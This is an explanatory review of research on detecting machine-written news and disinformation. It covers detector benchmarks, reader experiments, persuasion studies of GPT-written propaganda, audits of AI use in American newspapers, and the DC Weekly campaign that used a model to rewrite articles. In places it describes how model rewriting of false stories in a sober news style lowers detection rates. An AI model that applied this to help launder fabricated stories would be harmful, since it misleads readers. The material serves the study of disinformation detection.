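Even machine authorship looked hard to detect in some settings a few years ago. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2024) tested detectors on news-like posts of about 500 characters, or roughly 85 words. Six small, openly available models wrote the posts by continuing the openings of CNN articles. The researchers adjusted each detector to flag about 5 per cent of genuine CNN texts. Three existing detectors caught 57, 86 and 88 per cent of the posts by the model hardest to detect. An earlier, larger test had reported that two of them caught 99 per cent of news by a similar model. Some small changes in how the models produced the posts lowered the catch rates further, in the worst case from 86 to 24 per cent.

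The researchers also trained their own detectors, and the best caught 95 per cent of the same posts. But it was fitted too closely to CNN's writing. It correctly passed 94 per cent of human-written CNN texts as human, but only 60 per cent of human-written BBC texts. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues think the main difference between the two collections is American versus British English. This resembles the shortcut Verma found in the Reuters collection, where a publisher's house style served as a proxy for truth. GPTZero, a commercial detector, passed 90 per cent of the BBC texts, and more than 99.7 per cent of both collections at its normal, stricter setting.

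They concluded that detectors were not ready for use against machine-written disinformation. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but the best detectors have since become much better, at least on longer texts. The collections that Desai and colleagues used average 751 words per document and include news, essays, fiction, peer reviews and web pages. General models such as Gemini 4 Carbon received one document and had to judge who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, without special training, web access or other writing to compare.

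| Detector | Fully machine-written texts caught | Human ideas in machine prose caught | English human texts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| ProseLens, a detector from university researchers | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |
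| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

General-purpose language models have quickly become better at recognising machine writing. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 55 per cent accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose, GPT-5.2 (2025) averaged 75, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) averaged 94. Desai and colleagues suggest that models learn what machine text looks like from the web, where by one estimate machines wrote 31 per cent of the good-quality text in August 2026. If so, the spread of machine writing has made it easier to recognise. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the opposite in 2023, arguing that the gap between human and machine text would shrink as models improved.

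The false positive rates come from 9,687 English documents. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of them and Pangram flagged none, though Pangram's true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent. Even that is low enough to be useful on a large platform where machine-written articles are fairly rare. But the researchers left out all non-English texts and some English web pages because they might contain machine translation or machine-written summaries. The rates therefore apply to clean English text and may not hold for a newspaper in another language.

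### Checking the result on recent news

Most of the 24 collections are public, so the models might have been trained on some of the texts. To check this, Desai and colleagues ran detectors on 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test had been released. The frontier models' labels matched Pangram's on 93 to 98 per cent of them. Of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 per cent, or about four, as machine-written, and other models flagged up to 5 per cent.

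Nobody had independently established who wrote these articles, so "human" means only that Pangram classified them that way. Carbon's four extra flags could be mistakes or machine-written articles that Pangram missed, perhaps because a newer model wrote them. A machine-written article that both detectors missed would count as agreement. The test is good evidence that the models do not rely on memorised old texts, but it is a weak measure of the false positive rate on today's news. A better check of memorisation used 200 stories that people or models wrote after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy on those was at most about 3 points lower than on the older fiction.

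Some of the researchers have an interest in the results. Co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which gave the team free use of its detector, and another co-author works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The results do little to promote Pangram, though, because general models matched its specialised detector at a lower price. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, and Pangram's standard price for the same documents was $376. The testing company Vals AI had also reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

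The best detectors can therefore now distinguish full-length English news articles written entirely by a model from human writing. The evidence is less certain for very short posts, because short texts are generally harder to classify and the whole documents tested averaged 751 words, almost nine times the length of the posts in the 2024 test. Newer detectors are probably much better on those posts too, but the figures for whole documents don't show by how much.

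### Texts that a person started and a model rewrote

A false story that a person makes up and a model rewrites belongs in the middle column of the table above, where the best three models detected 81 to 83 per cent of such stories. The lower range given earlier, 77 to 81 per cent, comes from the smaller sample.

Both figures include very light edits, and in some texts from one collection a model had changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram labels a text machine-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, which is why Desai and colleagues did not score it on this category. Rewriting a sensational post as a wire-service story changes far more than 2 per cent of the words, so the detection rate for such rewrites is probably between 81 and 97 per cent.

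Text that a language model has edited also differs in style from text it has generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared the two using stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Across eight models and five kinds of text, a few features consistently separated generated text from human writing. The main ones were entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and lexical diversity, the variety of words, which were both higher in generated text. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. The strongest sign of editing was lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, which hardly helped to identify generated text.

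As a result, the same measurements were much worse at telling edited text from human writing than at telling generated text from human writing. A detector trained only on articles that a model wrote from scratch may miss rewritten ones. News could be especially hard, because news prose is already full of nouns, and a high lexical density might only show that a text is written in a news style. The frontier models recognise most of the edited texts, so they evidently pick up more than these few measurements do.

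### What a correct verdict leaves open

The best models are also good at the other half of the task. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose, the top three correctly attributed the ideas to a person 97 to 98 per cent of the time. Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims and events. So a detector might well report, correctly, that a person supplied a story's claims and a machine worded them. Here is how perfect verdicts of this kind would describe four articles about the Millbrook footbridge:

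| Article | Prose | Ideas | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reporter's account of the council vote | Human | Human | Yes |
| The resident's invented report of two deaths | Human | Human | No |
| A model's summary of the council minutes | Machine | Human | Yes |
| A model's wire-service version of the resident's report | Machine | Human | No |

The detector makes no mistakes about authorship here, but each verdict applies to both a true article and a false one. Jayson Blair's fabricated articles would also have passed as human-written, because the person named in the byline wrote them.

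The cues that detectors use are also poor guides to truth. The models in the test had to explain their verdicts, and they treated hedged statements as a sign of machine prose and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of human ideas. A careful reporter hedges when an inspector says that rust "may" have weakened a support, and an invented name and address can be as precise as real ones. Models' explanations of their verdicts can mislead, but these cues agree with earlier findings on machine writing.

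Some clues about authorship also bear on truth. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write news articles given only a topic and a length, then asked other models which company's model had written each one. The judging models described Gemini's articles as containing invented sources and quotes, and GPT's as pointing out gaps in the evidence instead of filling them. An article with an invented quote is at least partly false. But the models that wrote these articles had no facts to work from, and a model given a complete story to rewrite has less need to invent details. Contacting the person quoted is also a better way to check a suspicious quote than identifying which company's model wrote the article.

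Knowing which company made the model could still help an investigator who wants to ask that company about a customer. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least about 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers in the test, Fable 5.2 was right 35 per cent of the time, Opus 5.5 20 per cent and Argon 12 per cent. Many of these developers' models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

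Companies are also least likely to have records of what users asked these models for. A wrong attribution could also send the investigator to an innocent company. Each of the three detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. This is probably because a model trained on another model's output can pick up its style, and Anthropic has reported that Moonshot used Claude's output for training.

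### Whether a request for falsehood leaves a trace

The argument against judging truth by machine style assumes that models write true and false text alike. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*. They reason that people think differently when they lie, and that models trained on human writing may have inherited the difference. This extends Undeutsch's idea about witnesses to machines. If they are right, a request for fake news should leave a mark on even professional-sounding text.

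To look for the mark, they gave each article to a language model, LLaMA2-7B, along with an instruction to produce fake news. They then recorded the probability that the model assigned to each token the article actually contained. For an article with N tokens, the score is

score = (1/N) × Σ −log p(token)

The score is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. A low score means the article is close to what the model would itself write under the instruction. The false articles had lower scores on average than the true ones. Among 4,084 pairs of machine-written celebrity stories of similar length, the difference was statistically significant in 55 per cent, and in 72 per cent when the researchers looked only at the sentences that most affected another classifier's verdict.

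Wang, Yin and colleagues then trained a classifier on the probabilities. Its accuracy was 90.0 per cent on political stories, against 88.3 for the best rival detector; 93.7 on celebrity stories, against 90.8; and 89.0 on a set that mixed human and machine writing, against 87.9. Only the lead on celebrity stories is clear, at about 48 articles out of roughly 1,650. The political test set has only about 46 articles, so the lead there is less than one article. The F1 score of 92.6 reported for the mixed set also looks too high, because with 89.0 per cent accuracy and slightly fewer false stories than true ones, it could not exceed about 90.

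Some of their results support the idea of a mark. Removing the instruction to produce fake news lowered the classifier's performance more than using whole articles instead of selected sentences. Three differently worded instructions gave accuracies within about one point of each other. Adding an instruction to imitate the style of real news lowered F1 only from 92.4 to 90.1.

But ChatGPT also produced the true and false stories differently. The celebrity collection follows the procedure of Su and colleagues, so ChatGPT paraphrased the true stories but composed the false ones more freely. A model that composes freely tends to choose words to which another model assigns high probability, while a paraphrase has to follow the names, events and order of an existing article. That difference alone could give the false stories lower scores. A fair test would have a model produce true and false stories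 in the same way.

Style rewriting poses a more basic problem for the idea that deception leaves a mark in the text. What a model writes depends on the request and the story supplied with it, not on the user's reason for asking. Suppose that one Millbrook resident believes the report of two deaths and another made it up, and that both ask for a neutral news version of the same text. The model is equally likely to produce any given article for either of them, so no analysis of the article could reveal which of them was lying. A mark could come only from the story's content, so the detector would still have to judge a claim from the text alone.

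Wang, Yin and colleagues included a control with a harmless instruction to paraphrase. The resulting probabilities differed from those under instructions to produce fake news, which suggests that the wording of the instruction matters. This does not show that a false story written after a harmless request can be detected as machine-written. The models in their experiments are also old, ranging from the small open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J to GPT-4, and newer ones may behave differently.

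The method is more likely to work on articles that a model invented from scratch, because a request for an invented story differs from a request for an accurate report. Refusals already stop some requests for invented stories, at least on models that companies run themselves, but they do little to stop rewriting.

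## Experiments with human readers

A reader of a false news story, like a detector, may misjudge whether a machine wrote it and whether it is true. The story can also change the reader's opinions, which doesn't happen with a detector. Suppose three Millbrook residents read the wire-service version of the false report about two deaths on the footbridge. The first recognises a language model's prose but believes the report because the local paper uses a model too. The second thinks a reporter wrote it but doesn't believe it, having walked past the bridge that morning and seen it standing. The third doubts the deaths but comes away thinking that the council neglects its bridges.

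Most experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. Many also ask participants how credible a text seems. Unless the same people rate both true and false texts, these ratings don't show whether they can tell the two apart.

### Recognising machine writing

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had readers rate news fragments on two sliders, one from certainly machine to certainly human and the other from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. The 1,054 participants, mostly university-educated Europeans, made 2,318 judgments of fragments, nearly all written by six language models. They rated machine-written and human-written fragments almost the same on the machine-or-human slider, differing by only 0.04 standard deviations. Each model's average on that slider was between 44 and 55 out of 100,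 where 50 means the reader has no idea.

Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell machine-written fragments from human-written ones, but this design does not support so strong a claim. About 98 per cent of the fragments were machine-written, so the study may include only about 50 judgments of human-written text, too few to rule out a modest difference. The published counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would have made more than 5,000 judgments. The averages for the six models are based on far more data, but an average near 50 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that some readers were confidently right and others confidently wrong. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4o, from 2024.

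People who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. But nearly every text was machine-written, so anyone who suspected a machine every time would look accurate. The correlation may only show that people familiar with fake news were more suspicious.

A smaller study with a balanced design had a very different result. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, took articles from publications such as the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, length and source. Nine people then judged a first batch of 30 human and 30 machine articles. Here are their average results:

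| | Four people who did not use language models for writing | Five people who often did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written articles recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human-written articles wrongly flagged | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

When someone in the first group flagged an article, the odds that a machine had written it rose by a factor of only 1.1, compared with about 23 for the second group. The first group was nearly as confident as the second.

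The five frequent users then judged four more batches, which included paraphrased articles and others altered to sound more human. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once, when most of them took an article by o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, for human-written. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram did about as well. Individuals were less reliable than the group. One of the five identified just 5 of the 30 unaltered articles by o1-pro, and another wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human-written articles in the batch that also contained Claude's.

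Five people can't show how common this skill is. The researchers found one of them in their initial group of recruits and then looked for others with similar experience. The other four also did well, so the skill is probably not very rare among people who regularly edit or write with models. But the study covered articles that a model wrote from a title, and a person's article reworded by a model may be harder to recognise.

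The people without this experience often relied on cues that work badly for news, such as treating a neutral tone as a sign of a machine. Professional reporters write neutrally on purpose, so these readers flagged many human-written articles. The frequent users noticed more specific habits, for example that human writers keep repeating "says", while models tend to vary it with verbs such as "notes" and "explains".

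*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise machine-made text, images or voices. Only 2 of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50 per cent. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written short narratives 66 per cent of the time. The other came from a study of 21 women who chatted with a partner that might be a person or a program. Those warned of this possibility were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who were not warned.

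The count of 2 out of 24 somewhat understates how well people do. Ramos based the uncertainty of each estimate on the number of people, not the number of judgments they made, so a small group could hardly ever count as clearly better than chance. Two people who assessed personal statements for a physical therapy course were 97 and 99 per cent accurate, and even their result did not count. The review also searched only one database, Scopus, which may miss work from computer science, and the study by Russell and colleagues is not among the 30. Most of the texts were things like restaurant reviews, essays and personal statements, not news.

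Ramos's review is still good evidence that people in general are close to chance at recognising machine-written text. The results of Russell and colleagues are compatible with this, because a few practised readers can do very well without raising the average much. A newspaper could perhaps hire such readers to check who or what wrote its submissions, but Russell and colleagues did not test whether they could tell if the articles were true.

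### Telling true from false

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people about both authorship and truth. The texts were 220 tweets, not news stories, on eleven topics that attract false claims, such as vaccines and autism, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users had written half of them and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the other half. The scores for truth were:

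| Who wrote the tweets | False tweets recognised as false | True tweets wrongly judged false | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter users | 92% | 28% | 64 points |
| GPT-3 | 89% | 16% | 73 points |

The claim that GPT-3 disinforms better rests on the 3-point difference in the first column, which is statistically significant but small. People also recognised GPT-3's true tweets as true more often, by 12 points, so overall they separated true from false better when GPT-3 had written the tweets. This may have as much to do with how the tweets were chosen as with who wrote them. Real tweets can be ambiguous, and the researchers kept only the GPT-3 tweets that matched the request for a true or a false one.

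The same people did no better than guessing when judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet. They judged 67 per cent of the true tweets by people to be human-written, and 66 per cent of the true tweets by GPT-3. For false tweets, the figure was 60 per cent for both. They usually chose "human", and slightly more often when a tweet was true. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people treat whether a tweet is true and whether a person wrote it as the same question. On a five-point scale, taking part lowered their confidence in recognising machine-written tweets from about 2.7 to 1.7, and raised their confidence in recognising disinformation from 3.05 to 3.49.

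People judged truth well in this experiment, probably because they had seen many of the claims before. A report of a new and plausible event is a harder test. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) used ten English-language articles from South African news outlets and ten versions in which GPT-4o had changed or added claims while keeping the tone and length of the originals. Style rewriting does the reverse, changing the style and keeping the claims, but both leave readers with a false story that sounds like news.

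In the study, 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Schlippe and colleagues report how far each group was from the ideal rating, as a share of the largest possible error. On true articles the South Africans did better, with an error of 40 per cent against 52. On altered articles they did worse, with 62 per cent against 55. Turning these errors back into average ratings gives a simpler picture:

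| | True articles | Altered articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| People from other countries | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the altered articles slightly more believable than the true ones. The South Africans rated everything higher, which brought them closer to the ideal rating on true articles and took them further from it on altered ones. Schlippe and colleagues also attribute these results to this higher trust. The South Africans' better result on true news is therefore not evidence that they could tell which news was true.

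Local knowledge helped less than might be expected. The South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic equally often when they were right and when they were wrong (15.5 per cent each). In the one altered article that the researchers print in full, GPT-4o added unnamed insiders who questioned an official's motives, and even a South African who knows a good deal about the official can't know whether any insiders spoke to a reporter. People from other countries cited the quality of the writing more often when they were wrong (26.9 per cent) than when they were right (22.1 per cent). The study covered only ten events, and more than two-thirds of the participants were under 25, so the differences between the groups could easily change in a larger study.

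Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, compared how people and a language model judged a wider range of stories. They held a competition at Penn State University, where 110 people used language models to create 252 false stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of these and nine real articles without the internet. GPT-4o judged the same stories.

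People and GPT-4o each recognised about 60 per cent of the false stories, but GPT-4o did 68 per cent better than people on the real ones. Since GPT-4o can't have recognised more than all of the real stories, people must have recognised at most about 60 per cent of them and mistaken at least 40 per cent for false. When a person judged a story false, the odds that it was false therefore rose by a factor of at most 1.5.

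Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead on real news to its training on online sources. If that is right, the lead would shrink on news too recent to be in its training data. They also think warning the participants made them too suspicious, because they tended to call stories fake whether or not they were. Barring participants from using the internet probably lowered their scores as well, since looking things up helped in the small test by Schuster and colleagues.

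None of these experiments varied the style of a story while keeping its claims. In the nearest test, by Chen and Shu, ten readers recognised fewer false items after ChatGPT had rewritten them in a serious tone, but the test included no true items. To measure how much a professional style harms readers' judgment, researchers would need to show people true and false stories, each in a sensational and a sober version.

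### Changing what readers think

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found that stories written by GPT-2, a 2019 model much weaker than today's, could seem credible without changing readers' minds. They first showed people either a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship or an article that GPT-2 had generated from the opening of that story. People rated articles from the smallest version of GPT-2 much less credible than the *Times* story, but rated those from the medium and large versions about equally credible, and in one case more so.

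The second experiment used stories on immigration from the *Huffington Post*, Fox News and the Associated Press. Some people read the original, some a version by GPT-2, and some the GPT-2 version with a notice that a machine had produced it. Democrats found the *Huffington Post* story most credible, and Republicans the Fox News story, even though nobody had told them where the stories came from. No story changed people's attitudes towards immigration. Kreps and colleagues warn against assuming that credible-sounding text persuades people, at least on the topics they studied.

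The notice changed how credible readers found the stories, by an amount that depended partly on their politics. Republicans readily accepted that a machine had altered the *Huffington Post* story. Democrats also rated that story less credible when it had the notice, but the notice did not change their view of the Fox News story, which they already doubted.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found large effects on what people believed. They surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021, using six short articles from covert campaigns that were probably aligned with Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each of the six topics. The researchers summed up the main claim of each original in a sentence, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US border with Mexico. They then asked people how far they agreed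 with it:

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed or strongly agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| An article by GPT-3, leaving out two that did not make the main claim | 45.6% |

Reading an article by GPT-3 raised agreement with its claim by 19.1 percentage points, 83 per cent of the effect of reading the original article. Excluding the two GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended point left a gap small enough to be due to chance. The effects were fairly similar across age groups, political views and news habits.

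Some readers agreed with an article's claim without finding the article trustworthy. Of those who read the original propaganda, 47.4 per cent agreed with its claim, while only 38.7 per cent called it trustworthy. Readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals, but the originals were easy to match because they contained typing and grammatical errors.

The results of Goldstein and colleagues seem to contradict those of Kreps and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Most Americans already have a view on immigration, and one news story is unlikely to change it. Few are likely to have had a firm view on who had offered to pay for the border wall, so an article that asserts an answer gives them a reason to pick one. Goldstein and colleagues note that only some of the six claims are false and that others are debatable, so people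 who came to agree with a claim did not always come to believe something false. Their experiment does show that a machine-written article can persuade people of a claim about an unfamiliar matter almost as well as professional propaganda can.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with real propaganda from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites almost word for word, and afterwards it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers showed 880 US adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after.

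Articles published before and after the site began using a model substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 1 per cent of the scale between the two periods. This comparison is closer to style rewriting than anything in the other persuasion experiments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the site had also changed which outlets it took stories from. A fairer comparison would use the same article before and after a rewrite. The results still suggest that the site lost little or no persuasiveness by using a model to write its articles.

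Some evidence suggests that people prefer disinformation written by machines. *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models* (Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues, 2025) compares persuasion in propaganda written by people and by language models. *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, a press release by Jære about Alvestad's research, describes a test in which Americans rated disinformation without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They rated the machine-written texts as more credible and more informative, and significantly more of them wanted to keep reading those texts. The machine-written texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Alvestad.

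The release omits the number of people and the size of the differences, so the result deserves only modest weight. The pattern is plausible, though, because language models produce sober, informative text when they imitate news. Jære also reports that models tend to cite unnamed authorities with phrases such as "according to researchers", which look like attribution but give readers nobody to contact.

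### How these tests differ from ordinary reading

Most of these studies removed the name of the outlet so that people would judge the text alone, although readers outside an experiment usually know where a story appeared. This may make people look worse at judging truth than they are, since knowing that a story came from a familiar newspaper or an unknown website helps them judge it. It could also hide the danger of false stories published under names that sound like newspapers. The study of DC Weekly came closer to real conditions by copying the layout of the site's own pages.

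Loth and colleagues point out that their test also left out social cues. On social media, readers see a story alongside comments and can see whether a friend or a stranger shared it. A sceptical comment might help readers more than close study of the prose, but a trusted friend's endorsement might make them stop checking. We can't tell from the experiments here which effect is larger.

Experiments also make people pay attention. Goldstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed attention checks or finished the survey in under three minutes, and Wack and colleagues dropped people who took less than 90 seconds. In the experiment by Spitale and colleagues, people spent between 20 and 29 seconds on average judging the truth of a single tweet, which is probably much longer than they would spend on it while scrolling. This extra attention may make people better at recognizing false stories but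 also more likely to be persuaded by them, because someone who only glances at a story has less chance to notice a flaw but also takes in less of its argument.

Being asked to look for fakes changes behaviour too. The women who were warned that their chat partner might be a program did far better than those who weren't, and the Penn State participants became suspicious of real news. Half the stories in that test were false, but few are in everyday reading, so the same suspicion would make someone reject much accurate reporting. Suspicion can also grow with tiredness. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but fell after about 30, when people increasingly defaulted to "fake".

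In the persuasion experiments, people gave their opinions in the same survey in which they read the articles, so the results don't show whether a belief about the border wall lasts a week or affects a vote. Goldstein and colleagues think their figures may understate the danger, because newer models write better than GPT-3 and a campaign can expose people to many articles that make the same point in different words. That is plausible, but their experiment tested one article per topic.

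## Observations of newspapers and influence campaigns

People in an experiment read whatever the researchers show them, but outside experiments the harm a rewritten false story can do also depends on how many such stories exist, who publishes them and whether anybody opens them. Researchers can count machine-written articles by running a detector over a large sample, but finding out who is behind a website usually takes an investigation.

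### Machine-written articles in ordinary newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran every article through the detector Pangram, which labelled 5.2 per cent machine-written and another 3.9 per cent a mixture of human and machine writing. The earlier example of a perfect AI-text detector assumed that machines wrote 10 per cent of true stories, and newspapers seem to have been close to that by the summer of 2025.

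The share varied a lot between kinds of article:

| Articles | Flagged as machine-written or mixed |
| --- | --- |
| All | 9.1% |
| In newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| In newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

The rate also varied by subject and owner. Weather reports had the highest rate, 27.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for news about war and conflict. The rate was above 15 per cent at two newspaper chains and below 1 per cent at two other owners.

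The researchers found evidence against the idea that the figure for other languages comes from newspapers translating their own stories by machine. When they had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, translation usually made Pangram less likely to flag the text as machine-written, although they tried only one translation model. Whether a machine translation of a reporter's story should count as human-written is also partly a matter of definition, since the machine chooses the wording for the reporter's ideas.

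False alarms probably explain little of the 9.1 per cent. The researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release. It flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged newspaper articles would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate could be higher for small local papers, whose routine notices read differently from national opinion pages.

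Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Pangram had labelled half of these human-written and half machine-written, and GPTZero gave the same label to 88.2 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance, was 0.764. Because Pangram's labels split evenly, a program that guessed at random would agree with it half the time, so the calculation is

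kappa = (0.882 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.764

GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4 per cent of the articles Pangram labelled human-written but only 78.4 per cent of those it labelled machine-written, probably because the two programs treat mixed articles differently. The small disagreement about human-written articles matters more than it seems to, because the great majority of newspaper articles are human-written. If the same rates held across the whole audit, excluding mixed articles, each detector would flag between 5 and 6 per cent of articles as machine-written, but about a quarter of the articles GPTZero flagged would be ones Pangram had labelled human-written.

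Two detectors can also agree and both be wrong. Some of the researchers work at Pangram Labs, which stands to gain if newspapers worry about undisclosed machine writing. Still, the more recent tests of detector accuracy make the overall figure believable.

### Disclosure and errors

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI to readers. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it and 2 banned it. At the two that banned it, either someone broke the rule or Pangram flagged the article wrongly.

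Authorship was a useful hint about accuracy in this sample. The researchers reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one unfounded claim, such as a fabricated quote, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the machine-written articles and 5 of the human-written ones. But machine-written articles were so much rarer overall that, at these rates, about two-thirds of the articles with an unfounded claim would still be human-written. One wrong date also doesn't make an article a false story. The review was small, and the researchers' limitations section describes its scope as the authenticity of quotations, so it may have missed other errors.

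Some articles mix human and machine writing, and the newspaper may not notice. Pangram labelled one article human-written, but a quotation in it looked machine-written, and the source had probably sent it to the reporter in that form. Guest writers account for much of the machine writing on opinion pages. During the same summer, Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7 per cent of their news articles.

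### Older and newer counts

The audit covers newspapers only, so it can't show whether unreliable sites use language models more than respectable ones do. How much a machine-written article should worry readers depends on that comparison. In an earlier study, *Machine-Made Media* (2024), Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric made the comparison by monitoring machine-generated articles on both mainstream news sites and misinformation sites. Their measurements date from the first years of chatbots, and mainstream use has grown since.

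Pangram flagged 188 of the 1,000 US articles that Desai and colleagues collected in November 2026, about twice the share in the 2025 audit. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since the newer one mixes op-eds with news and covers only two days, and Pangram had also changed between the two studies. Still, newspapers probably did increase their use of language models, since machine text was spreading across the rest of the web.

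One of the 1,528 outlets in the 2025 audit seemed to consist entirely of machine-written articles credited to nonexistent reporters. The audit contains no evidence that anyone ran it for political ends, but a propaganda site can look the same.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

DC Weekly was a website with fake journalists, a professional template and a constant supply of fresh stories. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a coordinated campaign, in which many accounts or sites work together while hiding who runs them. The site published more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

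The rest of the site mainly served to make those stories look respectable. Researchers call it narrative laundering when a campaign puts an invented story on a site that looks like a news outlet so that others can cite it as news. Wack and colleagues, some of whom had helped to expose the campaign, had downloaded nearly everything on the site before the campaign became public. Their analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, so the invented stories were a tiny part of what the site published.

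On 20 September 2023, DC Weekly began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles. Until then, the simplest check for copying was to search for a sentence from a DC Weekly story, which could lead to the original article. After that date, these searches found nothing, but the stories still had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures as articles that other outlets had published on the same day. One article stated that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and mentioned Fox News. The operators revealed the copying only because they left the pictures and some of the model's notes in place.

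The operators used the model to help choose stories, translate Russian state media into English, and give mainstream reports a cynical slant. A slanted rewrite can keep every fact in a report and still mislead through its framing. After the operators began using the model, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period beforehand. Wack and colleagues chose that period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before September, and a comparison with those months would have made the increase look bigger. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of people working on the site.

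They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure is weaker evidence of this than it looks. A program estimated how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, and the average entropy, or spread, of these estimates rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is the spread within a typical article, so a site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, because the site had previously taken most of its stories from a few strongly partisan outlets and then began using mainstream ones too.

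The subjects also shifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that began in Israel that October does not explain it. The new sources might. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift could be an accident of how the operators used AI rather than a strategy.

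An AI-text detector could have helped investigators by showing that DC Weekly had started using a language model, but it couldn't have singled out the story about the yachts from among the thousands of rewritten articles whose facts came from elsewhere.

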